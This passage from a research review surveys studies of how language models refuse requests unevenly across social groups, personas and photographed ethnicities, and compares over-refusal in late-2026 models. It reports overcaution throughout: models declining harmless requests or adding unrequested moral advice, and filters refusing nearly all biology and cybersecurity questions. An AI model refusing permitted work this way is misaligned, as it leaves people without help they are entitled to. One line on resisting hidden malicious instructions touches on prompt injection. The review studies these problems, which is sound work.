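For Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment raised the total refusal rate for prompts about Jewish people by 0.53 points and lowered it for prompts about Latino people by 0.74 points. The mix of prompts therefore explains little of the total rates, and it cannot explain the rates of 16.32% and 11.52%, which count only harmless prompts. Those two rates do depend on the labels, so if statements labeled harmless are actually hostile more often for one group than another, part of the difference may come from justified refusals.

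Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well against harmful requests. Their detailed results support this mainly for Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, its highest rate for any group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for the same group, 0.05%, compared with 0.59% for prompts about Jewish people.

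### When refusal protects the people a text is about

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, looked only at harmful requests, where refusing is the right response. They turned 800 requests from an existing dataset into templates, filled in each template with the names of 41 groups, and gave the resulting requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

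The models refused most often when a request targeted Mexican, Jewish or transgender people, and least often when it targeted Americans, Canadians, French people, Taoists, or men or women in general. GPT-4o's refusal rates, however, did not differ significantly between gender groups. When a request combined an often-refused identity with a rarely refused one, the models typically refused it about as often as requests about the often-refused identity alone.

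Taken with the ToxiGen results, this suggests that caution about a group can block both abuse aimed at the group and harmless conversation about it. For example, a model that gives a higher risk score to anything that mentions Jewish people will block more of both. Auditors who test only harmful requests would then find that the model protects Jewish people unusually well, and miss that it serves them badly when requests are harmless.

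Some legitimate tasks require a model to read abusive text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or added moral advice to its rewrite. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 33%, depending on the model and the English dataset.

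They then compared each topic's share of the refusals with its share of all the texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, so if 10% of the texts mentioned a nationality, about 16% of the refused texts did. It was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender. The refused texts were also generally more toxic than average. The ratios do not adjust for that, so some of the difference between topics may reflect how hostile the texts were.

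### Who is asking

All of these audits vary the people a text is about, but a model might also treat the same request differently depending on who makes it. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4V, a model that reads images. They asked it to classify a person in an image as male or female, keeping the image and task the same but changing the user's gender identity in the prompt. GPT-4V refused transgender and non-binary users significantly more often. The task may have contributed, since classifying someone as male or female is more contentious when the user is non-binary.

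In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas. Their prompts asked how a persona, such as "a Black person", would label a text, so the persona was neither clearly the user nor clearly the subject of the text. The three tasks were to rate how offensive a text is, rate how polite it is, and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

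Across models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.67% for the Black persona and 12.34% for the white persona. It was about 8% for the Muslim and transgender personas and about 4% for the male and able-bodied personas. The high rate for the white persona does not fit a simple pattern of models refusing minorities most.

The choice of model mattered much more than the persona. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3 8B 23%, Llama 3.1 8B 6% and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. Among Google's Gemma models, the rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. The task was the next most important factor, with average refusal rates of 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the logical task. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, and that researchers who study only one model and one task can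 easily mistake other influences for bias against a persona.

Their results also show that mentioning any persona in the prompt can make a model refuse much more often. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 32B refused almost nothing on the offensiveness task without a persona, but refused 13% and 17% of the time with one.

### Questions about photographs

A photograph can reveal a person's apparent ethnicity even if the question about it doesn't mention ethnicity. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six image-reading models pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked the same neutral questions about each. Four of the models declined at most 2.2% of the questions for any group. But Qwen2-VL declined 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision declined 64.7% of those about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people.

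Each rate covers 1,000 responses but only ten computer-generated pictures, so something else in the pictures could account for part of the difference. But the gaps persisted when Liao and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, since one question asked about a person's positive qualities, which nobody can judge from a face.

### The models of late 2026

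Most of the audited models are older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused harmless requests and added unnecessary caveats less often than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and it handled harmful requests more safely. Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.2% to 99.8%. So adversarial training does not have to make a language model refuse more harmless requests.

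Anthropic's results for its Claude models are more mixed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5, released a month earlier, refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor in Anthropic's cybersecurity coding tests, but it also over-refused more. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

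These overall rates don't show whether the models refuse harmless requests about some groups more often than others.

Refusals now also depend, by design, on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk and to apply stricter limits to users known or predicted to be under 18. If the flags or age estimates are wrong more often for one group, members of that group will face more unnecessary refusals.

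Other refusals depend on the subject. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepts that its filters will block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's filters did at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5, the earlier model, refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic gives vetted people and organizations access to Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, so a biologist without that access may get refusals that a vetted colleague does not.
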